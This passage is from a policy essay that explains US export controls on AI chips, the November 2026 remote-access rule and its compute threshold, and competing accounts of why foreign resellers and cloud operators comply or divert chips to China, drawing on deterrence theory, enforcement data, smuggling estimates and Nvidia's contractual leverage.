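# Why cloud providers, distributors and resellers abroad comply with AI chip export controls, or do not

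## Who the intermediaries are and what US chip rules ask of them

Companies use AI chips to train and run large artificial intelligence models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of these chips to China and some other countries, arguing that they could speed the development of weapons and surveillance systems there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. Nvidia and other American companies design most of the chips, but the chips usually reach their users through intermediaries: server makers, distributors, resellers, data-centre operators and cloud providers. Many of these firms are in Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and other places where American officials cannot search offices or arrest directors.

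The controls therefore depend on companies that have no general duty to obey the US government. Some of them refuse business that the rules allow, while others, according to US prosecutors, have bought chips for hidden Chinese customers. People who study or run the controls give four explanations for this conduct: fear of American punishment, dependence on American supply and finance, the attitude of a firm's own government, and the limits of what a firm can find out about its customers. Weighing these explanations requires some knowledge of how the trade works and where US law applies to each firm.

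### From the designer to the user

A server with eight Nvidia chips may be installed in a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and used over the internet by engineers in China. Nvidia designs the chips in California but owns no chip factory, so a foundry in Taiwan makes them. A server maker, which may be Dell or Supermicro from the US or a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, builds the server. A distributor buys servers in bulk and a reseller finds the customer, although one firm may do both jobs and the largest buyers use neither. The data-centre operator supplies the building, power and cooling, and sometimes owns the servers too. Otherwise it lets floor space to a cloud provider, which owns the servers and rents out computing time. The company that rents that time, the cloud tenant, may use it or rent it to others.

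| Firm | Hold on the hardware | Customer it deals with | Law that applies besides US export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Little or none; factories in Taiwan make the chips | Server makers and the largest end customers | United States |
| Server maker | Until shipment | The buyer on the order, and the end user whom that buyer names | United States or Taiwan |
| Distributor | For a short time, in a warehouse | The reseller | The country where it trades, such as Singapore |
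| Reseller | Brief, or only on paper | The company that places the order | The country where it trades |
| Data-centre operator or cloud provider | For the machine's working life | The tenant | Malaysia, and the provider's own country |
| Cloud tenant | None; it reaches the chips over a network | Its own staff, or whoever rents from it | The country where it is registered |
| Final user | None | – | China |

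Each seller usually knows its direct buyer and relies on paperwork for information about everyone further down the chain. Nvidia can stop supply to all of them, but it cannot directly see who logs in to a machine in Johor. The operator or cloud provider is much closer to the user. It signs the customer contract, sends the invoices and can shut the machines off, and it keeps the hardware for years after everyone upstream has been paid. But its tenant may be a newly registered company that rents for somebody else.

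Customs records don't reliably show where servers end up either. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, finds that China's figure for server imports from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for server exports to China. This is partly because Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The customs category also includes ordinary, unrestricted servers. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the machines hold AI chips because the value per unit on the Indonesian and Malaysian routes is $350,000 to $450,000. That evidence is indirect, though it is hard to think what else in a server would cost so much. From this and private data, they estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more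 than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

### How US law reaches a foreign firm

A country's laws ordinarily bind people on its territory and its nationals abroad. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, reach further because they apply to goods, even after the goods leave the United States. Sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a *reexport*. Handing it to a different user, or putting it to a different use, within the same foreign country is an *in-country transfer*. Either can require a US licence. A Singaporean reseller that ships an Nvidia server to Johor makes a reexport, and a company in Johor that passes the server to its neighbour makes an in-country transfer, even if no American takes part in either deal.

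Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but the *foreign direct product rule* brings them under US rules. Goods made abroad fall under the EAR if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere rely on American design software and production machines, so the rule reaches very widely. BIS widened this family of rules again with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The version for advanced computing now applies to all destinations.

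BIS puts foreign companies, institutes and individuals on the *Entity List* by name, and nobody may supply them with controlled items without a licence. Many of the other controls depend on where the item is going or how it will be used. The distinction between destination and use matters to foreign intermediaries because a shipper needs a licence for a controlled destination however innocent the customer looks, but generally needs one for a controlled use only if it has *knowledge* of that use.

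Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, not just certainty. Officials may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. A reseller therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask why a month-old company with no website wants fifty servers. BIS publishes lists of such warning signs, which it calls red flags. But a firm that asked, received a plausible lie and had no reason to doubt it may not have knowledge under this standard.

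The regulations also forbid anyone to sell, finance, store, use or service a controlled item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. This extends US law to people and firms that never ship anything, such as banks that lend against servers and technicians who repair them.

Export controls differ from sanctions, which restrict dealings with a party whether or not American goods are involved. The US Treasury administers most American sanctions. *Primary sanctions* bind Americans and transactions that pass through the United States, such as a dollar payment that clears in New York. *Secondary sanctions* penalise foreign firms for dealing with a sanctioned party even when the deal has no link to the sanctioning country. For example, Washington can cut a Chinese refinery off from the dollar system for buying Iranian oil, even if the refinery pays in yuan and the deal involves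 no American goods. Chip export controls apply only where the chips are involved, so BIS's authority over a data centre in Johor comes from the hardware inside it.

### The rules from October 2022 to May 2026

BIS released the first of the modern chip rules on 7 October 2022. According to BIS (2023), it created new control categories for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and restricted supplies for supercomputers and some chipmaking in China. A Chinese group could still easily get around the rule by having a subsidiary in another country buy the chips and install them there.

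The October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November, closed this route with a *headquarters test*. It required a licence for sales to any company, wherever located, if the company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the set of countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 of these countries, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan. The rule also extended the licence requirement to many other destinations, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, and added five red flags for sellers to watch for. It did not extend the requirement to Malaysia and Singapore, so a buyer there without a parent in an embargoed country could still order without a licence.

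Firms had already complained that they could not follow the 2022 rule. One commenter warned that small companies, and even large foreign multinationals, would either not know whether they were complying or would "over-comply" by refusing legitimate trade. BIS disagreed that only a handful of experts could understand the controls, but still simplified how chip performance is calculated.

Neither rule covered rented computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, traces the gap to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS repeated that view in 2014. The headquarters test could therefore stop a Chinese company from buying a server in Johor, but the company could still lawfully rent one there from a Malaysian owner, and this kind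 of *remote access* became an ordinary business.

In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It imposed a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled the weights of some closed AI models, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. Firms had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. That month, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

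The abandoned rule had moved the headquarters test for the top category of chips into its new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then declined to enforce. Exporters asked whether the test had lapsed too, and a year passed before BIS replied in writing. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, states that the test still applied, so a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia had needed a licence since November 2023 and still did. The guidance added that bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, "until further notice". Any reseller that had read the May 2025 announcement as a general release was therefore mistaken. But some exporters seem to have been honestly unsure what the law was, which makes it harder to treat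 every sale in those twelve months as defiance.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An interim final rule takes effect before the public comments on it, with a deadline of 19 January 2027 in this case. BIS (2026) stated in its announcement, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Its purpose was to bring limits on remote access to chips into line with the existing limits on physical shipment. The text uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.

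The central provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they have knowledge that the chips are destined for a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. The data centre may be in any country, although some early press accounts placed it in an embargoed one. BIS decides on applications case by case.

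The drafters kept the control on the hardware and made the licence depend on who will use it, without declaring that renting out a chip is an export. Wiley therefore describes the old cloud opinion as narrowed but not quite overturned. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still lawfully build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad, because the chips in it need never be exported. To a foreign operator, the new control feels much like a secondary sanction, because the operator's legal position now depends on whom it serves.

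"Significant" has a number. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's computing power that US rules use. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the factor of 2 counts these steps separately. Manufacturers' data sheets already count both, so in practice one multiplies the published speed by the bit length. That speed must be the "dense" figure, whereas Nvidia's headline figures often assume sparsity, a technique that skips zeros and doubles the apparent rate.

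For the H100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2023, the data sheet for the standard server version gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. Without sparsity the rate is half that, 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th chip exceeds the threshold, which is reached in the ninety-fifth eight-chip server. The B200, from the later Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 36,000, so the 334th chip exceeds the threshold. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* gives similar, rounder figures of 750 H100s or 330 B200s.

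| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 333 |

Ninety-five H100 servers draw roughly one megawatt, which is small beside a commercial data centre of a hundred megawatts or more. A Chinese start-up that rents a few dozen servers stays under the limit, but a company that trains large models would soon exceed it.

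It is less clear which computing power counts toward the threshold. TechPowerUp counts every accelerator in the data centre. On that reading, a site with 10,000 H100s would need a licence even if a single Chinese tenant used only 200 of them. Morrison Foerster and Wiley count only the computing power provided to companies from the listed countries, which would put the same site well below the limit. BIS's own summary fits the law firms' reading better, because it describes data centres that supply significant volumes of compute to such companies. Morrison Foerster still lists the threshold and the method of aggregation as points on which industry should consider commenting.

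Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a tenant over several sites, because it applies across "linked data centers", meaning facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve customers from the listed countries from their other machines. Building the chips into a foreign-made product does not help either. The EAR normally disregard foreign goods with only a small share of controlled American content, under the *de minimis* rule, but that allowance is unavailable here. Indirect access also counts, so if a Singaporean cloud reseller rents 800 H100s in Johor and trains models on them for a firm in Shenzhen, the chips count as serving the Shenzhen firm.

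Perhaps the heaviest demand on operators comes after delivery. Suppose a data centre buys chips for a Japanese client without needing a licence, and two years later a Chinese company replaces that client. BIS requires a licence for the change, and the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain it. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a holder who had no part in the original sale. Under earlier rules, the need for a licence was mainly settled at shipment. Operators must now keep checking whether they need one for as long as the chips run, and BIS expects "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. The rule sets a 90-day deadline for data centres that already served customers like the Chinese company in this example.

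Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows each visitor, need no licence under section 744.24 because BIS does not regard them as the same kind of threat. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, video or code, as TechPowerUp notes. The same rented chips can run either kind of system, so an operator who relies on the exemption needs some idea of what its tenant is running.

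The second main part of the rule applies to particular countries. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries, now requires a licence because the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. *Diversion* is the passing of a controlled item to a user or use that the rules forbid. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, and BIS has said that it may also act against governments that tolerate evasion. The licence requirement has no TPP threshold and does not depend on what the supplier knows, so it covers a single server for a Malaysian university as well as a sale to a front company.

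This second requirement does not cover chips destined for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States, provided the shipments are reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster says the shipper must file them. An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Johor without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. The exclusion does not extend to section 744.24, so the American company still needs a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese tenant for anything but a recommender system.

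## The view that fear of punishment decides

A data-centre operator in Johor that gives a Chinese tenant chips without the required licence breaks American law, and BIS can fine it. Many officials and analysts think such a firm's behaviour depends largely on the size of the fine and the odds of having to pay it. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress that penalties used to be so "anemic" that too many companies saw export controls as a cost of doing business. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), speaking for the bureau's enforcement arm, argued that fines under present law are still too low to deter violations, and that higher ones would give companies a reason to invest in compliance. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) blame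 smuggling partly on the bureau's lack of money and staff.

The economist Gary Becker gave this reasoning its standard form in a 1968 paper, *Crime and Punishment*. Becker treated an offender as somebody who compares the gain from an offence with the penalty, allowing for the chance of escaping it. Applied to a firm that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, the condition for complying is:

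G < p × F

G is the extra profit from the forbidden deal, p is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the firm, and F is the penalty. Suppose a reseller can sell $100 million of servers to a hidden Chinese buyer and make $20 million more than it would from lawful business. If BIS can fine it $200 million, the reseller should refuse once the chance of that fine passes 20/200, or 10 percent. If a court would also confiscate the $20 million, the break-even chance falls to 20/220, or about 9 percent.

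### The penalties

The $200 million in the example is the largest civil fine the law allows on a deal of that size. Civil fines don't require a criminal trial. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, which the Justice Department has to prove in court.

| Penalty | Maximum | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | Twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher | BIS |
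| Criminal fine | $1 million per violation | A court |
| Prison | 20 years per violation | A court |
| Forfeiture | The goods and the proceeds | A court |
| Denial of export privileges | Up to ten years after a conviction | BIS |

A denial order bars a firm from dealing in goods subject to the EAR and bars others from supplying it with them, so the firm could lose future business as well as money.

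Peters compared the fixed sum of $374,000 unfavourably with the $1.2 million that arms export law allows. The difference hardly matters for AI servers, because the maximum fine is twice the deal's value for any deal above $187,000, and a single server on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes is typically worth $350,000 or more. At that maximum, a deal breaks even when the chance of being fined is half the profit margin, so 10 percent for a margin of 20 percent and 30 percent for a margin of 60 percent. BIS sometimes imposes the maximum. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, $252 million over $126 million of machinery that reached China through a Korean subsidiary.

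Margins on smuggled chips can be much wider than 20 percent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research group that tracks computing power, suggests that resale prices may be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. In one transaction it cites from press reports, servers worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. The gain before expenses was $53 million. A fine of twice the resale price would be $206 million, so the deal would look bad only if the seller expected at least a 26 percent chance of paying it. However, Grunewald and Fist found reports from 2024 of smuggled chips that cost little more than legal ones in the United States, so this case may not be typical.

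### Firms with nothing to lose

The arithmetic assumes that the reseller has $200 million. As Grunewald and Fist point out, anyone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may take years to expose it. If the reseller is a shell with $50,000 in the bank, F is $50,000, whatever figure BIS announces. Even if BIS were certain to find out, the owners would come out $19.95 million ahead, provided they had moved the profit elsewhere first. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*.

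Prison should deter owners where a fine cannot, because they can leave a fine to a shell company but must serve a prison sentence themselves. But an American court needs the defendant in custody. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so an owner who lives there runs little risk if they avoid travelling to countries that might extradite them. Directors in Singapore or Malaysia are more exposed because both countries have extradition treaties with the United States, although extradition generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both the requesting and the extraditing country.

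Fines follow the same pattern. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 53 administrative cases in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, with civil penalties of $108 million, of which $95 million came from one American software company, Cadence Design Systems. Foreign companies also pay penalties. Kessler cites a $36 million settlement with Bosch, and Peters cites a $1.5 million penalty on Exyte, a German builder of chip plants, for failing to prevent transfers to companies on the Entity List. Both have substantial American businesses that they want to keep. Penalties that deter such companies may have no effect on a three-person trading company in Kuala Lumpur.

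### What BIS has to work with

BIS's enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal 2025. For 2026, according to Kessler, it has $122 million and 299 positions, with 25 officials stationed overseas. For 2027, the administration has asked Congress for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. The number of positions doesn't show how many experienced agents there are, and the law firm Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* describes significant staff turnover at the bureau.

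Few of the bureau's staff work where the chips go missing. When Grunewald and Fist wrote in June 2025, one export control officer handled inspections, investigations and outreach for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The bureau had six such officers across East, South and Southeast Asia and, as of May 2024, reportedly only two Mandarin speakers on its staff. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Congress has since provided for officers in Taiwan and Finland.

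These officers carry out *end-use checks* to establish whether a buyer is genuine and whether goods are where they should be. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. The 25 export control officers made about 88 percent of them, or roughly 65 each, and the checks cover every kind of controlled product. A visit can also give a false impression. Grunewald and Fist retell a press account of a broker who rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that 2,400 H100s would be in place if Nvidia's inspectors visited. Some weeks later the chips left for China. A government officer who visited during those weeks would presumably have seen nothing wrong.

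The bureau's investigations led to 65 convictions in the same year, with prison terms averaging about 41 months per defendant. The bureau also detained 705 shipments and seized 232. These totals are a poor guide to AI chip cases, because those convicted include people who sent firearms to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela, as well as some drug traffickers.

Punishment is also slow. A defence lawyer whom Gerut interviewed expects current investigations to take several years to produce charges. The government has five years to bring charges, and Peters has asked Congress to extend that limit, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law. In February 2026 Huizenga, a subcommittee chairman, complained that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had still received no penalty over chips that reached the Chinese company Huawei. He called the case the worst export control violation in American history,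 in remarks published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. TSMC has said that it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that more agents would pay for themselves. He expects fines to exceed the nearly $152 million requested for 290 agents and 23 support staff, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Peters's figures support that, since the enforcement arm brought in about $278 million in fines, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal 2025, more than three times its funding. Grunewald and Fist calculate that penalties on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the budget increase proposed at the time. But revenue is a poor measure of deterrence, because BIS would collect nothing if every firm obeyed. An agency that has to earn its budget also has a reason to pursue companies with money over shell companies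 that can't pay fines.

### How many chips get through

To estimate the odds of punishment, researchers need to know roughly how many chips are diverted, but nobody can count them directly. In October 2023, CNAS estimated that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. Later estimates are far higher, and all come from models in which researchers choose a plausible range for each unknown, draw values at random many times and see how much the results vary.

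Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes by which restricted chips could have reached China in 2024. In the first, small shell companies buy from resellers, and dealers in China sell the chips on. Journalists had found about 70 such dealers, so the model assumes between 38 and 150, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the second, cloud companies set up as fronts in South and Southeast Asia order in bulk and send part of the hardware to China. The median estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips, though they warn that some were probably fake.

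Epoch AI uses two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 combined. The first adds up the chips that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing, discounts the total for false or exaggerated allegations, and scales it up for undetected cases. The second estimates sales by dealers inside China. The first gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many H100s, and the second about 700,000. Combining them gives 660,000, perhaps a third of all the AI computing power in China. These figures exclude chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

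A third estimate, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projects CNAS's 2024 figure through 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

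The agreement between the three estimates is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS result, and Epoch AI borrows the CNAS ranges for the number of dealers and their sales. Epoch AI's other method depends heavily on two sets of allegations, which account for about 250,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in its list of cases. One is the charges over Supermicro servers, where the main defendant has pleaded not guilty, and the other is press reports about the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips was diverted. Still, a great many reports would have to be false for the total to fall to the level that CNAS expected in 2023.

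The closest published figure to p comes from the same study, in which Epoch AI assumes that about 25 percent of diverted computing power is eventually discovered, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. This is an informed guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also covers only the chance of discovery, which does not always lead to a fine. If one illegal deal in four is discovered, the reseller with $20 million to gain should still go ahead unless discovery leads to the full $200 million fine at least 40 percent of the time.

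Another rough test is to compare fines with the value of the trade. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone is 280,000 smuggled chips. At about $31,000 each, the price implied by the allegations in the Supermicro case, they were worth nearly $9 billion. All the penalties BIS reported for that year, for goods of every kind, came to $324 million, or less than four cents per dollar of smuggled chips. The reseller in the example makes twenty cents on the dollar. More fines for 2025 violations will come in later years, but to match the reseller's gain they would have to be several times larger and fall on the smugglers.

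### Whether heavier penalties would help

In Becker's formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment. Critics of heavier penalties doubt that this holds in practice. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that certainty deters more than severity, and showed that this should be expected if offenders like taking risks. A larger fine also adds no deterrent for a chip smuggling company that could not pay the smaller one. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect, because smugglers combine several tactics. Its proposals focus on sales and shipping. The government would certify distributors and require them to use approved logistics firms.

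Recent evidence gives the critics some support. Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, while Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 to 280,000. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, partly through Southeast Asia. But this is a weak test of deterrence, because the United States also tightened its controls in 2025, which made smuggling more profitable, and many of the fines were for older conduct by American companies that had nothing to do with AI chips.

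Heavier penalties may discourage firms from looking closely at their customers. Grunewald and Fist argue that because criminal liability depends on wilfulness, companies have an incentive to do minimal checks and learn as little as possible about who ends up with the chips. BIS can impose civil fines without proving knowledge, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so.

Grunewald and Fist would rather raise the odds of detection, both by hiring agents and by paying informants a share of the penalty, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for fraud. The commission's programme pays 10 to 30 percent and has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people since it began. It accepts tips from foreigners, which matters because most violations of the chip controls probably take place abroad. A sales clerk in Singapore may know within a week about a violation that would take an American investigator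 years to establish. An award of several million dollars could also make it dangerous for a shell company's owners to trust their own staff, though the owners would be no easier to arrest.

The argument that prosecution deters is strongest for large companies, which have assets within reach of American courts and executives who travel. They can't observe p, so they estimate it from what happens to others, and a few prominent cases may change that estimate considerably. Supermicro is not a defendant in the case over its servers, but since the arrest of its co-founder it has faced an internal investigation and a further subpoena from the securities regulator, as Gerut reports. A defence lawyer quoted in the same article now tells companies in the business that a thorough review of their compliance programmes is "totally essential".

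Some evidence suggests that such programmes stop illegal deals. Prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using a false Thai buyer, and that one company's compliance controls stopped the purchase. The large penalties of 2025 and 2026 cannot explain the refusal, because they came much later.

Nvidia's recent conduct is also hard to attribute to fines. Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, reports that the company announced the expansion in the week its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress. This suggests that political pressure can change how a very large firm behaves, whether or not it expects a penalty. Politics can also weaken the threat of punishment. Mascaro and Jalonick (2026), in *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with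 hearings*, report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delay in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed. A foreign reseller that saw one part of the US government waiting for another to act would have had reason to think its own chance of punishment was fairly low.

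## The view that dependence on American supply and finance decides

On this view, foreign firms obey US rules mainly to keep doing business with their suppliers, banks, insurers and customers, and would do so even if BIS never collected a fine. A data-centre operator in Johor may have little to fear from an American court, but it still depends heavily on American companies. It needs next year's chips, spare parts and software updates for the machines it already runs, and dollars to pay for them. It has probably borrowed to buy its servers and insured them, and some of its best tenants may be American. Its suppliers, banks, insurers and tenants can all stop dealing with it without going to court.

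### Hubs and chokepoints

Two American political scientists, Farrell and Newman (2019), set out the general theory in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They start from the finding that large networks tend to grow unevenly until a few hubs have far more connections than everyone else. Much of the world's money, information and trade passes through such hubs. A state with authority over a hub can use it to gather information about everyone who depends on it (the *panopticon effect*) or to cut others off (the *chokepoint effect*). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

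Their opening example is the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018. The United States then reimposed penalties, many of which applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the country. The French finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet", but the penalties still mattered because of the American position in the global financial network.

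A state has this power only if it has jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that can make the hub act. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers, with the internet. The United States and its allies could watch SWIFT's traffic and shut banks out of it, as long as they agreed. Washington could make American internet companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet.

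Nvidia fits the theory fairly well. It designs the chips that most operators want, its headquarters are in California, and the EAR let BIS forbid its sales. But an operator needs Nvidia mainly when it buys chips, whereas a bank needs SWIFT for every transfer. Servers already in Johor will usually keep running after Nvidia stops dealing with their operator. Nvidia's power over an operator therefore comes mostly from being able to refuse its next order, which matters most to operators that plan to grow.

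### How a supplier polices its customers

Resellers that join the Nvidia Partner Network agree to let Nvidia obtain their monthly sales data from their distributor, and Nvidia may end the agreement at any time, with or without cause. Under Nvidia's agreement for AI products, cloud companies that offer Nvidia's AI software together with hardware may also have to join a programme, and customers must report any known or suspected misuse of the software.

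When chips are scarce, the supplier decides who gets them. Nvidia's *Terms of Sale* (2025), which cover its own online shop, allow it to refuse or limit any order and to refuse shipment for any reason. Nvidia negotiates its largest deals privately, but a supplier can usually decline an order it has not yet accepted without a special clause. Even a later delivery can be expensive for an operator that has promised computing time to tenants.

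Contracts also restrict what happens after the sale. In Latin America, Dell's *Reseller Terms of Sale* allow a partner to sell only to end users in its territory and forbid it to appoint further resellers. Dell's terms for China define an end user as a company buying for its own internal use, and require the reseller to include trade-compliance terms in that company's contract. If everyone follows these terms, the supply chain is short and Dell's partner knows who has the machine.

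Customers remain tied to Nvidia through its software after the chips are delivered. Nvidia's (2026) licence for its business software requires customers to obey the EAR and to bind their own users to terms at least as protective. Its list of restricted destinations names Russia, Iran and several others but not China, so a customer has to know that the general duty to obtain export licences covers China too. Nvidia or an independent auditor may inspect a customer's records, normally no more than once a year, and the software may collect data to check for violations. If Nvidia ends the agreement over a breach of law, the customer loses support and must delete the software.

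These terms can bind a foreign reseller whom an American court could not otherwise reach. If BIS fined a Malaysian reseller for shipping servers to Shenzhen, a Malaysian court would probably not collect the fine, because courts in common-law countries such as Malaysia and Singapore generally refuse to collect another government's penalties. They are more willing to enforce a foreign judgment on a private contract if the defendant had accepted the foreign court's authority, and members of Nvidia's partner programme accept the courts of Santa Clara County, California. Nvidia can also stop supplying the reseller without suing. The reseller would then have to bring any case in California, under terms that let Nvidia end the agreement without cause and cap Nvidia's liability at $10,000.

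A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it does not bind a customer in Shenzhen who has signed nothing. A *nominee buyer*, which buys in its own name for a hidden customer, may sign a promise not to resell with no intention of keeping it.

In 2026, Nvidia used its power to refuse customers on a large scale. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July *Financial Times* report that the company had drawn up a list of approved buyers in Asia and left off more than half of its previous customers there. The tougher vetting covered Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Nvidia sent staff to data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. Excluded firms could reapply if they made changes.

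In November Nvidia reportedly told cloud providers to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). The instruction applied only to new contracts, and sales staff passed it on by word of mouth. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Renting to Chinese tenants was still generally lawful, so no prosecutor could have imposed the cap. Within two weeks, however, BIS issued a much stricter rule. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent about 4,900 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's cap, if its sales are proportional to its chips, but only 757 without a licence under the BIS threshold.

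Finance works in a similar way. A bank that lends against servers relies on their resale value and on the tenants' rent, and an operator that loses its supply is a worse risk on both counts. That gives lenders, including those behind Malaysian data centres, a commercial reason to ask who the tenants are. The bank is also directly exposed, because the EAR forbid it to finance a known violation and most large banks need dollars. Stan notes that Nvidia, which supplies chips, also backs data-centre financing.

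### Future business in the deterrence formula

Becker's condition for complying, G < p × F, compares the gain from a forbidden deal with the expected fine. It leaves out future business. Adding that gives:

G < p × F + q × V

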